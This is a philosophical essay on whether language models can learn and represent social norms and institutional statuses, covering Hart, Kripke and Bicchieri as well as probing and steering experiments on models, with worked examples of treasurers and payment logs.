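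Butchard and D'Amico's *Alone Together* (2015) raises a different objection, that incentives can't account for strictly collective action, in which people do something together and not just side by side, and that the theory therefore can't explain money or property. In *The Incentivized Action View of Institutional Facts and the Searlean View*, Smit and his co-authors reply that they never tried to reduce collective action to anything else, and that if some institutions need shared intentions, those intentions are one more source of incentives. The reply seems sound, since the definitions don't specify where the incentives come from.

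### What a predictor could recover

If a status is a signal plus a pattern of response, then a model can learn it by learning how the response depends on the signal. Suppose a record of 1,000 disputes between pairs of farmers states who arrived first, who was taller and who ended up using the land. A model trained to predict who used the land will learn that arrival order determines the outcome and height is irrelevant. It can then identify the owner of a new field without being given the rule or the word "owner".

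This works only if the signal is in the data and varies. If the record leaves out arrival order and everything related to it, the model can only guess, and will be right half the time, even though the farmers follow their rule perfectly. If Eva arrives first in every entry, the model can't distinguish "the first to arrive uses the land" from "Eva uses the land". To tell them apart, it would need entries for days when Finn arrived first.

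People's behaviour doesn't by itself reveal which signal they are responding to. Guala and Hindriks tell a story about two tribes, named after the Nuer and the Dinka, who graze their cattle on opposite banks of a river. When the river dries up, each tribe keeps to its own side of the old riverbed. The tribes could have acted on thousands of other signals, such as the weather or the day of the week. Game theory can't explain why people settle on a particular signal, and Guala and Hindriks leave that question to history, psychology and biology.

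Even with everyone's payoffs, a model couldn't work out whether Eva or Finn owned the field, because the payoffs are compatible with the opposite rule too. If both followed that rule, so that the second to arrive fought and the first yielded, each would again average 1 and neither would gain by changing. The record would also lack the payoff of −1 that keeps the arrangement stable by deterring the second arriver, because farmers who keep to the rule never fight.

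A statement of the rule can supply what is missing. In another version of the story there is no river, and the elders of the two tribes meet on an open plain and announce a boundary. Guala and Hindriks treat the announcement as one more way of coordinating, with no more creative power than a coin toss. For a learner, however, it is exceptionally good evidence, because everyone can learn from it where the boundary is on the first day, before there is any record of grazing by the new rule.

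The distinction between signal and response also applies to Ana, whom the board dismissed on 1 March. Suppose the clerks' strategy is to process large payments approved by whoever the board has most recently appointed. In the first week of March they still process payments Ana approves, but only because they haven't heard about the vote. Their strategy hasn't changed, so an equilibrium theorist can agree with Searle that she is no longer the treasurer. If everyone, including the board, knowingly keeps treating her as treasurer for ten years, the clerks are no longer acting on the vote, and the theorist will probably say that she holds the office again. The payment log looks the same in the first week and in the tenth year because it contains only the response.

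### Norms as patterns to complete

The strongest case that models can learn norms from data comes from a theory that doesn't rely on equilibria. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A convention can persist even if somebody would gain by departing from it. A sanction is any remark or action that conveys approval or disapproval. Behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, widespread among strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative.

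On this definition, a norm depends on how people react to an act, not on how often they perform it. This deals with Searle's worry about promises better than a theory based on frequency. Even if most people break most of their promises, there is a norm of keeping them as long as others conventionally disapprove of those who break them.

Leibo and colleagues also propose a mechanism, in which a person has something like a language model in the brain. Memories and the current situation enter a mental workspace, and a network completes the pattern, much as a language model continues a text. Someone who has often met with approval for eating vegetables may come to think "I am a vegetarian", and this thought will shape what she orders for dinner. Eventually the network may never produce meat as an option, even without that thought.

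Nobody in this model calculates payoffs, so the theory can easily explain why preferences often follow practice, as when people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society. Leibo and colleagues grant that game theorists, including those who favour rules in equilibrium, can explain such cases too. But they compare the additions this requires to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to save a mistaken theory of the planets.

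If people acquire norms by completing patterns, and language models complete patterns too, then models don't seem to lack any faculty that norms require. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that AI safety researchers posed in 2016. A cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but set aside a stray phone, because the phone probably belongs to someone. The researchers expected such common sense to be hard to specify for a machine. A language model already has it from its training text, and a user can tell the model to behave as a human janitor would. A learner can also pick up the norms for positions it doesn't hold, just as people who aren't judges know how a judge should behave in court.

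The inference from people to machines is only as strong as the model of people, which Leibo and colleagues offer as a useful way of talking, not as a description of what humans really are. Their definition also fits some deontic statuses better than others. Disapproval is a good guide to etiquette but a poor one to legal permission, because people also disapprove of lawful acts.

The theory also covers general rules better than facts about the status of particular people and things. The robot can learn that wrappers are usually rubbish, but not that an artist is saving this one for a collage. A model can learn from patterns of approval and disapproval how students should act, but not whether a particular stranger is enrolled.

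## Why a regularity in behaviour does not fix a rule

Anyone who explains statuses as patterns of behaviour has to say which patterns amount to rules. Nearly all drivers stop at red lights, and in some streets nearly all households draw their curtains at night. Only the drivers are following a rule, though the two behaviours could be equally common. Even when people do follow a rule, their past behaviour usually fits several different rules.

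### Habits and social rules

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart worked out the difference between a habit and a social rule in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter *Sovereign and Subject*. He compares a group that goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads in church. Most members of each group regularly do the same thing, but Hart finds three differences:

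- If someone skips the cinema, nobody need object. If a man keeps his hat on in church, others criticise him or press him to take it off.
- The churchgoers regard the man's lapse as a good reason for criticising him, and he usually agrees.
- People can share a habit without noticing that they do. A rule exists only if at least some of them see the behaviour as a standard for the whole group.

Hart calls this last feature the internal aspect of rules. A spectator can record that chess players all move the queen in the same way, but the players also have views about how everyone ought to move it. Having such views doesn't require any particular feeling, and Shapiro points out in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) that it doesn't require moral approval either. A judge who applies the law only to collect a salary can accept it in Hart's sense.

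In the next chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart contrasts people who use a rule as a guide with observers who don't accept it. The most detached observer records only what people do and what happens to those who do otherwise. At a junction, this observer learns that a red light is a sign that cars will stop, much as clouds are a sign of rain. In a passage that Finnis (2007) quotes in *On Hart's Ways*, Hart says that for the drivers the light is a signal to stop and therefore a reason to stop.

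When a car drives through a red light, an observer who expected it to stop has made a wrong prediction, whereas the other drivers think that the driver did something wrong. Suppose half the cars ignore the light at three in the morning. An observer who takes the hour into account will correctly predict that a car has an even chance of stopping, but every driver who goes through is still breaking the law.

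A record of behaviour that includes punishments still doesn't fix a rule. The nineteenth-century legal theorist John Austin held that saying someone has an obligation means they will probably suffer if they disobey. Hart replies that a man who has fled the country or bribed the police can still have a duty to report for military service, even though he runs no risk of punishment. Conversely, a robber with a gun can oblige someone to hand over money, but the victim has no obligation to do so. Where there is a rule, people treat a breach as the justification for a hostile reaction, as well as grounds for predicting one.

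Hart's other objection to habits concerns succession. He imagines a king, Rex, whose subjects habitually obey him. When Rex dies, nobody has yet obeyed his son, so habit cannot make the son's first order law. But the order can be law at once if the subjects accept a rule that the eldest son succeeds. That rule covers the son even while his father is alive, when every recorded act of obedience is to the father.

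People can understand a rule without accepting it. Shapiro distinguishes the detached observer from one who describes the attitudes of a group's members without sharing them, as Hart does as a theorist. Hart's argument is therefore an objection to learning traffic law from a count of cars, but not to learning it from driving manuals, court judgments and angry letters about people who drive through red lights.

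### Expecting others to act and expecting them to mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which explains social norms by two kinds of belief. An empirical expectation is a belief that enough other people in the group conform. A normative expectation is a belief that enough of them think one ought to conform and may be ready to punish anyone who doesn't. On her account, people who follow a social norm prefer to conform on condition that they have both expectations.

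Most people brush their teeth in the morning, and they would do so whatever they expected of others. Driving on the right depends on an empirical expectation, since each driver wants to do what the others do. Paying dues to a club that can't check who has paid usually depends on both an empirical expectation that others will pay and a normative expectation, the belief that others think one should pay. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), Bicchieri observes that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying dues, but few people would accept a similar excuse from a soldier who had murdered prisoners. She concludes that people follow social norms conditionally but regard moral norms as unconditional.

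The same expectations can produce different behaviour. The encyclopedia describes a 2010 experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which one player proposed how to divide ten dollars with another. The proposer could choose an equal split, take eight dollars and leave two, or let a coin decide between these divisions. Most participants believed that a majority thought both the equal split and the coin appropriate. Proposers chose the coin most often when the other player would know they had. When the other player couldn't distinguish a coin toss from a deliberate choice, proposers most often chose to take eight dollars. Someone who saw only those choices might conclude that the group found it acceptable to take eight.

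In an extreme case, a norm may persist even when people have stopped doing what it requires. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving members of the Ik, a people of Uganda, hunted alone so that they wouldn't have to share what they caught. A record of their meals would contain no sharing, even though the duty to share explains why they hunted alone.

Researchers can get evidence of normative expectations by asking people. Krupka and Weber (2013) had participants rate how appropriate various actions were and rewarded them for matching the most common answer, so participants had a reason to report what they thought others believed, whatever their own opinion. Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict how other people would divide money. A learner could also use data of this kind, but a log of actions doesn't contain it.

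### Plus, quus and a payment log

Suppose it is already clear that people are following a rule. There is still the question of which rule. The best-known version of this problem comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus":

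- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit both plus and quus. The two functions first give different answers when she has to work out 68 + 57, which is 125 if she meant plus and 5 if she meant quus. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer.

If she cites an instruction she once memorised, the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way. If she says that she was always disposed to answer 125, the sceptic can reply that some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add them, and can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Kripke adds that a disposition concerns what she would answer, whereas the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine what she should answer. He calls the conclusion that nobody means anything by their words "insane and intolerable", and looks for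 a way to go on talking about meaning without the kind of fact the sceptic demands.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom uses the problem to argue against reducing norms to regularities. He argues that any finite set of acts displays many regularities at once, and whatever someone does next will continue some of them and break others. An act is irregular only in relation to a particular regularity, and the acts alone don't determine which one matters. If any regularity counted as the rule, every act would follow some rule and nobody could make a mistake.

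A payment log presents the same difficulty. Grace is the treasurer of a housing cooperative that made 240 payments last year. Clerks approved the 200 payments below 10,000, and Grace approved the other 40, the largest of which was 48,000. A learner that has only the log might consider two rules for the treasurer. Under the first, she may approve a payment of any size. Under the second, she may approve payments up to 50,000, but larger ones need a board vote. Both rules fit the log, but only the first allows Grace to approve the 68,000 invoice that a builder sends in January.

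| Payment | In last year's log? | No-limit rule | 50,000 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | Yes | Grace may approve | Grace may approve |
| 48,000 | Yes | Grace may approve | Grace may approve |
| 68,000 | No | Grace may approve | Grace may not approve |

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Let N be the no-limit rule and L the 50,000 rule, and suppose the learner begins by thinking N four times as likely as L. By Bayes' theorem, its odds after seeing the log are

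P(N | log) / P(L | log) = [P(log | N) / P(log | L)] × [P(N) / P(L)] = 1 × 4 = 4.

Assuming the rule doesn't affect which bills arrive, the first ratio is 1 because both rules allow every payment in the log. The odds would still be 4 to 1 after 2,400 such payments. Testing the learner on payments held back from the log wouldn't expose an error either, because a learner with the wrong rule would get them all right.

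Many other rules would fit the same behaviour. The limit could be 49,000 or 60,000. The permission could belong to Grace personally rather than to whoever is treasurer, or it could have expired on 31 December.

The cooperative's problem is milder than Kripke's, though. Kripke's sceptic lets the speaker know everything about her own mind and past behaviour, and claims that still no fact settles whether she meant plus or quus. The cooperative has a rulebook, so there is a fact about Grace's limit, but the learner hasn't seen it. Brandom's argument that behaviour doesn't determine a norm is a good reason to doubt what a learner infers from a log, but it doesn't show that the right answer can't be found.

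### What narrows the choice

A learner doesn't have to treat every rule that fits the data as equally likely. The definition of quus needs an extra clause, so a learner with even a slight preference for simple rules will choose plus. Kripke rejects simplicity as a solution because it can help someone choose between two hypotheses but can't explain what makes one of them true. This is a fair objection if the question is what meaning is, but it matters much less for the cooperative, where the rulebook makes one of the hypotheses true.

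The simplest rule may be wrong in this case. A rule with no limit is shorter, but organisations often cap what a single officer can approve. A language model that has read many sets of financial regulations might therefore expect a cap, probably at a round number. That expectation, learned from data, would be a better guide than simplicity, but it would give only probabilities and do little to distinguish a limit of 50,000 from one of 60,000.

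Criticism and correction are much stronger evidence of a rule than regular behaviour is. Suppose Grace approves the builder's invoice, and the bookkeeper writes beside it, "This should have gone to the board." If the bookkeeper is right, that one comment rules out the no-limit rule, which 240 approvals couldn't do. Hart's own account supports this reply, since he holds that people show that they accept a rule through their criticism, their demands and their use of words such as "ought" and "wrong". According to Shapiro, people who accept a rule intend to conform to it, criticise those who don't, refrain from criticising the critics, and put their criticism in evaluative language. Other people can observe most of this, and a good deal of it ends up in text.

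Brandom's answer to this reply is that criticisms are themselves a finite set of acts. The bookkeeper's note is consistent with a limit of 50,000, a limit of 60,000 and a rule that all building work needs a vote. The bookkeeper may also have misread the rulebook. Brandom argues that an act is wrong because punishing it would be correct, not merely because somebody punishes it. This explanation uses the notion of correctness that the theory was supposed to explain.

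He adds that a punishment may itself be a change of status. In his example, members of a community may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from the right kind of tree. If the others beat an offender with sticks, anyone can see the punishment. But if they instead take away the offender's right to attend the weekly festival, an observer sees only that someone is absent, which could happen for many other reasons.

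These points are objections to defining norms as patterns of criticism, but they are weaker objections to using criticism as evidence of norms. A learner can infer Grace's limit from complaints without supposing that the limit consists of them, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash without thinking that measles is a rash.

Human learners also have only finite evidence. A new treasurer, for example, sees some past approvals and receives a few corrections. People encounter norms mostly as common behaviour that others enforce with sanctions and social pressure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes them. If finite evidence made rules impossible to learn, no child could learn one. The argument from finite evidence therefore can't by itself show that models lack something people have.

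It does allow for a difference in degree. People who learn a rule are usually much like those who already follow it, so they tend to find the same continuation natural. A model may have other tendencies, and could agree with people about every ordinary payment but differ on an unusual one. The new treasurer can also ask the board about the 68,000 before signing, which a model that only predicts log entries cannot do.

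### True in principle or merely common

Whether models learn more than frequencies is an empirical question. The most relevant result concerns a different distinction, which Hu and colleagues tested with sentences about tigers and cars. The psychologist Sandeep Prasada and others had argued that nobody could learn this distinction by association, because "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" have the same grammatical form. They thought that people must already have it.

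Hu and colleagues collected ratings of 208 statements from 84 people, on a scale from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and still scored 2.6 when it began "Because they are airplanes". Adding the same phrase lowered the score for the statement about passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. People also rated how common each property was, so the researchers could test whether the distinction remained after controlling for prevalence.

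They tested six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, by comparing the models' internal representations of each thing and each property. "Airplanes" was closer to properties like having wings than to properties like having passengers, but the difference largely disappeared after controlling for prevalence. The researchers questioned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly, presenting each statement 15 times. The t statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty), was 2.05 for GPT-3.5, barely above the usual threshold of about 2. For GPT-4 it was 5.18. GPT-4's ratings also followed people's ratings of individual items more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.49 for GPT-3.5.

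The six older models differ from the GPT models both in size and in how the researchers tested them, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to size. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is easier to interpret because the test was the same.

The result weakens the general claim that no learner can pick up a distinction unless the form of the sentences marks it, because one success is a counterexample. Hu and colleagues don't know what made the difference for GPT-4. Perhaps the distinction shows up across many texts, since people describe an aeroplane without wings as damaged and one without passengers as empty. The corresponding argument about norms holds that nothing in a record of cars stopping marks the stops as obligatory, so a learner that works from patterns can never find out that they are. That argument now needs a further premise, because other kinds of data may contain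 what the record lacks.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, but a newer study gives similar results. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) tested twelve models on seven types of general statement. All twelve rated properties that belong to a kind in principle as more characteristic than the rest, and nine ranked the seven types much as people do. The hardest comparison was between statements like "ducks lay eggs" and "cars have radios". Only some ducks lay eggs, and people rate properties of this type as less common than those of the radio type, so a model that relied on frequency would rate the radio type as more characteristic. Seven of the twelve models still rated the duck type as more characteristic, but the other five did not, so not all recent models have this ability.

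Neither study tests norms. Tigers have stripes because of their biology, whereas Grace's limit depends on a decision that a board can change and that the cooperative next door may have made differently. A trait that belongs to a kind in principle also isn't a duty, since a dog with three legs has broken no rule. A direct test would use pairs of acts that are equally common in a group, only one of which the group requires. For example, members of a club might all sign the visitors' book and all hang their coats by the door, and the model would have to predict which omission the others would criticise. A harder version would include rules that most people break, like the speed limit on an American highway, so that a model relying on frequency would get them wrong.

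## What it takes to represent a status

A model that correctly predicted which omission the club would criticise might have learned what the club requires, or only that people complain more about unsigned books than about coats. Telling these possibilities apart requires an account of what it is to represent a status and some way of looking inside the model.

### Representing a status, being guided by it and having it

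A noticeboard that names Ana as treasurer only represents her status. Payment software that looks up the treasurer before it releases money also uses that status. Only Ana holds it, so she can approve payments and can be dismissed. A historian can represent the office of consul without being a consul, so whether an AI system could hold an office is a separate question from whether it can represent one.

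Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that norms can't guide language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single score, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to score higher. For Sarma, a system responds to norms only if it won't trade away certain boundaries for any gain and can stop when it is about to cross one. Sarma argues that a single score makes everything tradeable, so if accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. And when an act is forbidden, the system doesn't stop but moves on to the next best output.

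This argument moves too quickly from how developers train a model to how the trained model works. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject a similar inference about truth. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in some domains, and a model that learned to predict text may do so too. Whether a system trades accuracy for user satisfaction also depends on how many points each is worth. If satisfaction can never add more than 50 points, a system that maximises the score will never give up accuracy for it, and will behave as though the boundary were absolute. Sarma could reply that this is still maximisation. But Sarma also holds that no outside observation can establish that a system has the required mechanism, so no experiment could show that a model had met the standard. In any case, Sarma separates representing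 a norm from being able to enforce it, so the argument leaves open whether a model can represent a status.

### From information to representation

The philosopher Fred Dretske based his theory of content on the way some things carry information about others, as smoke does about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that carrying information, in his sense, is factive, meaning that a state carries the information that Ana is treasurer only if she is. Representation must therefore involve more than carrying information, because a representation can be false.

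Dretske and Ruth Millikan both used the idea of function to explain error. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a rock with a thermometer. Both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of indicating it, so only the thermometer can get it wrong. For Millikan, a thing's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why things of that kind persist. Training gives a neural network roughly this kind of history, because it keeps the adjustments that improved prediction. But that history may not settle whether the function of one of the network's internal states is to track authority or the wording that accompanies authority. Nicholas Shea adds that correct representations should help explain why behaviour succeeds, and incorrect ones why it fails.

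Jacqueline Harding applied these ideas to language models in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023). On her account, a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein, who study belief, also require coherence. A model that internally marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change how the model marks it.

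Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, disputes the requirement that a representation be capable of error. He argues that an inaccurate representation can still lead to success, since a driver who keeps to the highways does as well with a map that shows only the highways correctly as with a fully accurate one. This is a good objection to tying representation to success, but the requirement is worth keeping for statuses, because the possibility of error distinguishes a belief about who is treasurer from a mere trace of what is written in the minutes.

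### Four tests on Ana and Ben

Information is the easiest of the criteria to meet. The standard measure is mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose the association's log contains 100 payments above 10,000. Ana approved 40 of them before her dismissal and 10 after it, and Ben approved the other 50, so only 40 were authorised. The uncertainty about whether a payment was authorised is 0.97 bits. Knowing who approved it reduces this to 0.36 bits, so the approver's name provides 0.61 bits, nearly two thirds of the total.

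A model with an internal state that encoded only the approver's name would therefore meet the information criterion. If it accepted every payment from Ana and rejected every payment from Ben, it would be right 90 times out of 100, but wrong about all ten payments that Ana approved after the vote. A useful test has to consist largely of cases like those ten, in which the status and its correlates conflict:

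| Case | What the correlate suggests | Ana's or Ben's actual authority |
|---|---|---|
| Ana approves a payment on 5 March, as she always has | She has authority | None |
| Ana is on holiday in February and approves nothing | She has no authority | She has it |
| Ben approves a payment and nobody objects | He has authority | None |
| In February a false rumour spreads that the board has dismissed Ana | She has no authority | She has it |

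An experimenter could test for error by giving the model forged minutes that record Ana's dismissal in February, and later revealing the forgery. A model that represents her status should then treat its earlier record of the dismissal as mistaken and Ana as treasurer all along. One that only tracks the latest announcement might treat her as dismissed and then reinstated, and therefore classify her February approvals as unauthorised.

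Testing for use means changing the internal state and checking whether the model's decision about a payment changes too. Testing for inference means asking the model what else follows from Ana's dismissal. She is no longer allowed to approve large payments, but those she approved in February remain valid, and she might still be a member of the association. The inference test matters most to philosophers such as Brandom, who explain a claim's meaning in terms of what follows from it.

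Correct answers in these cases still wouldn't prove that the model represents authority. Yetman imagines Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. She may get there because she has a map, or because she always turns right and that happens to lead to the school. Similarly, a model might reject Ana's March payments because it rejects everything dated March. More varied cases would expose that shortcut, but Yetman argues that behaviour alone can never establish what a model represents, so researchers also have to examine its internal workings.

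### Reading a model's activity with a probe

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The small model Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and produces 3,584 numbers per token at each one. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some piece of information from these numbers. A common kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a probe of authority, a researcher would collect texts in which someone approves a payment, label each one "authorised" or "unauthorised", and record the model's activations at the last token. An algorithm would adjust w and b until p matched the labels, and the researcher would then try the probe on new texts. The probe sees only the activations,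 never the text.

The best-known success is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on millions of move sequences from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Yetman reports that up to 99.99% of the moves it produced were legal. When the researchers removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data, the figure was 99.98%, so the network can't simply have memorised games. Probes could recover the board position from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

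Every game in Othello-GPT's training data followed the rules, so the legal moves were just the moves that occurred. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model learned what the rules allow or only what players do.

A successful probe may also have detected only a correlate of the property it was meant to find. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but their accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". They had detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Similarly, a probe for authority could be detecting the word "treasurer" instead of authority.

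A probe's failure shows less than its success. Yetman compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but if the child gets stuck, an adult may still manage. Similarly, a model may be able to use information that a simple probe can't find.

### Changing the activity with a steering vector

A probe may also read information that the model does not use, a possibility that *Representation Without Control* (2026) stresses. Researchers can test for this by changing the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how to build a steering vector from two contrasting sets of examples. For Ana, these would be texts in which the approver has authority and texts in which the approver lacks it. The vector v is the average activation over the first set minus the average over the second. While the model processes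 a new text, the researcher replaces the activations h with h + αv, where α sets how much of v is added. If v affects the decision, the model should become more likely to release a payment. Researchers have used this method to find a direction in the activations that affects whether models refuse requests.

Steering can mislead too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that its effects depend heavily on the layer, the strength and the prompts, and that a steering vector may activate an unintended correlated feature. Steering a model towards "authorised" might just make it more agreeable. The experiment would need control questions whose answers steering should not change, such as whether the payment exceeds 10,000 or whether Ana is a member.

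*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) shows that information a probe can read from a model may have little bearing on what the model decides. The paper studies questions with an unstated practical constraint, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most leading models answered "walk", although the car has to be there to be washed. Probes could tell whether the constraint applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B, but the strength of the probe's signal barely predicted the model's decision.

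The researchers then took activations from a version of each question that stated the constraint outright and copied them into the model as it answered the original. This raised the odds of the right answer over the tempting one about 600-fold in Qwen3-14B but changed almost nothing in GPT-OSS-20B. These constraints are about what will work, not what the rules allow, but a model could fail in the same way with the rule about treasurers, in that it might register that Ana has lost her office and still release her payment.

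### Impossible is not the same as forbidden

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that models represent a related kind of distinction. The researchers sorted sentences into four categories: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with "yesterday"). For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between the activations for matched sentences to get a vector from one category to the other. They then classified two new sentences by checking which one's activations lay further along the vector.

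In models with at least two billion weights, the vectors were as good as or better than the model's sentence probabilities at telling apart every pair of categories the researchers could test on new material. The vectors also reflected people's uncertainty. All the participants thought a person could stay awake for five hours, 53% thought so of five days and 5% of five years. Estimates based on the vectors in one model were 94%, 67% and 25%, whereas estimates based on sentence probability stayed around 60%. The researchers also report preliminary evidence that the vectors can be used to steer what a model writes.

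This is good evidence that a model trained on text can represent more than how likely a string of words is. It isn't yet evidence about obligation, because although logicians use similar tools for necessity and obligation, whether an event could happen and whether a rule allows it are independent questions. Ben's approvals, for example, are possible and, in his office, quite probable. The vector from probable to improbable also corresponded closely to people's ratings of how likely an event was, and likelihood is one of the correlates that a test of permission has to exclude.

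A researcher could adapt the method by writing two texts that end with the same sentence, "On 5 March Ana approved a payment of 12,000." One text would first report that the board voted four to three to dismiss Ana, and the other that the motion failed by three votes to four. The researcher could then compare the activations at the final full stop, where the wording is identical and only Ana's authority differs. The resulting vector might represent only the outcome of votes, so the researcher would have to test it on other offices, other ways of losing them, and rules absent from the original texts.

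### Probes of permissive and prohibitive judgments

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, comes closer to permission. Shi paired everyday moral scenarios with two kinds of question. One was about whether an action was acceptable given a social rule, and the other was about whether it was acceptable given its effects on people. For each kind, the correct answer was permissive in half the examples and prohibitive in the other half. In three models of seven or eight billion weights, Shi found one direction that tracked the kind of question and another, almost unrelated, that tracked whether the answer was permissive or prohibitive. A probe for the answer was right on all 240 test examples, which came from the same sources.

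That perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The model's own answers were right only 61% of the time, so either the model failed to use information it had, or the probe had picked up a cue in the wording. Shi's results for the other probe, which identified the kind of question, make the second explanation plausible. A classifier that only counted words also scored perfectly on the original material. On 32 newly written items, the probe's score fell to 59%, while a simple keyword search scored 75%. Wording is a particular risk here because, as Park and colleagues found, words like "must" lead models to identify obligations that aren't there.

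Steering along the permissive direction changed the model's answers, but the effect was much larger for questions about rules than for questions about consequences. The direction therefore seems tied more to how the question is phrased than to permission in general. The labels also came from moral benchmarks, and an action can be morally acceptable even if an institution forbids it.

Models may have no general internal marker of rule-breaking. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for internal features that respond when a sentence breaks a rule of grammar, and found none that responded to all the kinds of error. Grammar differs from law, and models can often avoid mistakes that they don't mark internally, but the result is a reason not to assume that parking offences and invalid payments activate the same feature.

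Comparing probes is a promising way to test for the right inferences. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses the weights of separately trained probes to study how a model relates moral concepts. The same approach could test whether a model relates "forbidden" to "permitted" as deontic logic does.

### Civic role and the default answer

Ceresa and Ceresa used related methods to argue that models lack the structure of civic life. They told three small models to respond to everyday situations, such as a child falling over in a park, as either a "communal" or an "independent" person. They used the difference in activations as a direction for what they call civic role. They did the same with other words, then measured where 35 new situations fell on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (civic) when the prompt contained none of these words. For comparison, they ran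 an existing honesty test on the same models.

| Measure | Llama 2 (13B) | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role: communal or independent | −0.047 | 0.008 | −0.039 |
| Responsibility: obligated or independent | 0.219 | 0.052 | −0.176 |
| Relationship: accountable or independent | 0.810 | 0.326 | 0.801 |
| Honesty | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.905 |

The low scores for role are consistent, but they measure which way a model leans by default, when nothing in the prompt raises the matter. A model can represent a distinction without leaning towards one side of it, just as a person can know who chairs the parish council without thinking about it when they see a child fall over. In fact, the method depends on the model representing the difference between "communal" and "independent", and the resulting directions correctly sorted all 20 held-out pairs.

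The scores also depend on the word at the other end of the scale. In Llama 2, responsibility scores 0.673 when the alternative to "obligated" is "procedural", but 0.219 when it is "independent". "Role" here doesn't mean an office either, since a treasurer can be as independent-minded as anyone. Ceresa and Ceresa say that they measured internal structure, not what models can do, and that the models have the components of civic reasoning but don't organise them around civic life. That raises a reasonable concern about how assistants frame people's problems, but it doesn't show that the models can't represent who holds an office.

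### The octopus and the promise

Ceresa and Ceresa also make a theoretical argument, based on Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies, then cuts the cable and poses as one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, it has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone.

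According to Ceresa and Ceresa, the text lacks the authority that gives an utterance its force, not contact with objects. They expect a model trained on word patterns to treat a school's discipline policy as optional advice.

The octopus example is weaker for promises. Suppose one islander promises over the cable to send a weather report every evening at six. The octopus can't observe bears through the cable, but it can intercept the promise, the reports, the apology for a missed one and the message releasing the sender from the duty. It therefore has access to the acts that created and ended the obligation, though it might still fail to understand them.

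Authority is harder to represent. If the octopus poses as the islander who received the promise and sends "You needn't bother any more", it releases nobody, because the promise wasn't made to the octopus. The words are the same as in a genuine release, so the islander who reads them is fooled too, despite fully understanding promises. That islander lacks evidence about who sent the message, and any reader without that evidence would be in the same position.

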